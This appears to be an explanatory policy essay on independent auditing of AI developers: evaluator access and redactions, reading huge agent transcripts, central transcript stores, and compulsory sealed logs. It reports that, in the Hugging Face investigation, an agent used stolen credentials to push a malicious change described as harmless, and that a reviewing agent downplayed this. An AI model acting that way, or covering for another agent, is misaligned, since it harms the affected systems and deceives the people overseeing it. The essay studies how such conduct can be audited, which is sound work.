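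METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to Altman's promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says that METR's staff have company hardware and office space, and may publish on risks and incidents without prior approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares them to the inspectors regulators place in large banks. But a bank can't choose whether to have inspectors, as Anthropic can. METR is also the only evaluator with these terms. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

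### The argument over redactions

Developers fear that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. According to The Indian Express, measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring them from working at two developers at once. Two people familiar with the talks said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish. Anthropic keeps the right to approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text.

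Some earlier arrangements were more restrictive. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside assessors' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that METR (2026) published in June. After an exercise at Anthropic in March, METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report and shared a redacted version with only some METR staff.

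Critics reply that a trade secret may be the evidence an auditor needs. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports a dispute over new model designs that might reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Competitors would value details of how such a model works, but an auditor also needs to know whether its written reasoning still shows what it is doing. Anthropic encourages staff to speak freely to METR but excludes model architectures because of the risk of leaks, and that exclusion could cover designs like these.

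According to the same article, OpenAI fired three safety researchers after a leak investigation in which security staff examined their personal phones. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and denies firing them for raising concerns. The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and one says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Whoever is right about the firings, an embedded evaluator learns less if employees are unsure what they may say. Clear written rules would help, as the researchers have urged.

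Evaluators also have to consider whether a company will invite them back. Wijk and colleagues admit that fear of discouraging future invitations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the work's basic scope and terms. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased others. Some readers of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, refused to call the report independent. One wanted outsiders to have powers like those of air-crash investigators, with a law compelling access if companies refused it.

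Evaluators can at least tell readers how much a redaction matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, opens by stating that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the text says so. Wijk and colleagues made a similar statement. In the monitoring pilot, however, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo's terms are better. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from gossip and still lets readers see where an inquiry was blocked.

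### Too much for people to read

Full access doesn't help much if there is too much material for anyone to read. Suppose the 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation averaged three million tokens each, a cautious estimate given that many ran to several million. A person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly 100 working years to finish them.

Wijk and colleagues therefore sent GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often directed other agents, to read the transcripts. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of computing. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators checked what they could but had to trust the agents on much of the rest. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors,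 but that they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

Wijk and colleagues had another reason to doubt the analysis, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced it, had also taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, said that the analysis might have made it sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the analyzing agents were lying, but doubted that they would have noticed a lie.

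Using another company's model to read the transcripts would reduce the risk of collusion, but would send one developer's secrets to a competitor. Running an openly downloadable model on the auditor's own machine would avoid both problems if the model were good enough for the work. Whichever model auditors choose, they could plant known incidents among the transcripts and report how many the model found.

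### What a central store would put at risk

A public body that held every developer's transcripts would not need a company's permission to investigate it or its executives. It could also compare companies and preserve evidence that one of them wanted to delete, but it would be dangerous to build.

A central store of transcripts would attract thieves. If each developer and the store both had a 5% chance of leaking their transcripts in a given year, copying a transcript to the store would raise its chance of leaking from 5% to almost 10%, because the developer would keep the original. One successful attack on the store would also expose every company's source code, passwords and customer files. Attackers are already interested in organisations that work with developers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems,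 though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A government could demand the transcripts or run the store itself. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to misuse AI to seize power, so a store under a president's control might strengthen one of the people it should guard against. Sharing the records among several branches of government would reduce that danger, but each additional recipient is another place they could be stolen from.

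Employees would have reason to fear the store too. A company looking for the source of a leak could search it for anyone who had asked a model how to report a safety problem. The employer may already hold these records in its own log, but a permanent outside copy would remain after the employer deleted its own, and the person's next employer could find it. Strict limits on searches by name would help, as would a log of all searches that the people named in it could check.

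Letting auditors work on the developer's premises avoids the extra copy, but it leaves the company in control of the door.

### Making some steps compulsory

A law could require only the steps that reveal little and leave the rest optional. For example, every developer could be required to publish a root for its internal log each day, but not to disclose any entries. In a dispute a year later, the developer could not rewrite the log without detection, and if it refused to open the records, outsiders would know they existed.

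An inspector could also request randomly chosen entries to check that the developer still had the content behind its commitments. If the developer had lost 1% of its transcripts, 300 requests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If it had deleted only three out of a million, the chance would be less than 0.1%. Random checks would therefore catch careless record-keeping, but they would rarely detect a few deletions made to hide something. Compulsory roots would also not help with an event that nobody recorded.

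A law could also make developers encrypt their transcripts under threshold keys, so that several keyholders would have to cooperate to unseal them, and would do so only after a serious incident. Investigators would then have evidence that the company could not edit, and nobody could browse it in the meantime. Deciding what counts as serious is difficult. OpenAI did not consider the DseWiki episode a security incident, and the Hugging Face breach fell below California's legal threshold. If unsealing had depended on these judgements, the transcripts would have stayed sealed in both cases. Victims and regulators should therefore be able to request unsealing, and most of the keyholders should come from outside the company, so that an executive could neither block access nor arrange it secretly.

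The keyholders would also have to decide how much of the record to open. Transcripts from 7 to 13 July would have explained much of the attack on Hugging Face, but not the warnings in May or the later attack on OpenAI's systems. The keyholders could start with a short period and extend it when investigators gave reasons, recording each extension in a public log.

A third possibility is to compel companies to answer approved questions. Beers and Toner describe a 2023 trial of OpenMined's software at Dailymotion, a French video site. Without seeing the site's data, researchers tested whether its algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive ones. But Dailymotion could have refused to take part, as could the system's owner in every OpenMined trial up to then. Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop, and point to an American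 bill that would make social media companies give information to researchers with projects vetted by the National Science Foundation. A regulator could vet questions for AI developers. A developer could then object to an output that revealed too much, but not to the question itself.

People have tried several of these parts separately:

| Part | What people have tried |
|---|---|
| Commitments to a log, checked by outsiders | In regular use for website certificates; research prototypes for AI agents |
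| Approved programs run on private records | Trials at Dailymotion, Twitter and LinkedIn |
| Tests in which both sides keep secrets | Google DeepMind's 2026 pilot, on a model and not a log |
| Sealed reports that open when two match | Callisto, for reports of sexual assault |
| Outside investigation of an AI incident | The Hugging Face investigation, at OpenAI's invitation |
| Compulsory outside investigation | Aviation accidents; GovAI has proposed it for AI |
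| Compulsory commitments to AI developers' internal logs | No known trial |
| Developers' transcripts sealed until a serious incident | No known trial |

Developers and regulators could rehearse the last two with invented transcripts, much as OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute practised with an old public model. A rehearsal would test whether the keys worked and how long it took to open a file, but not whether a company would keep recording candidly once it knew that outsiders might read the file.
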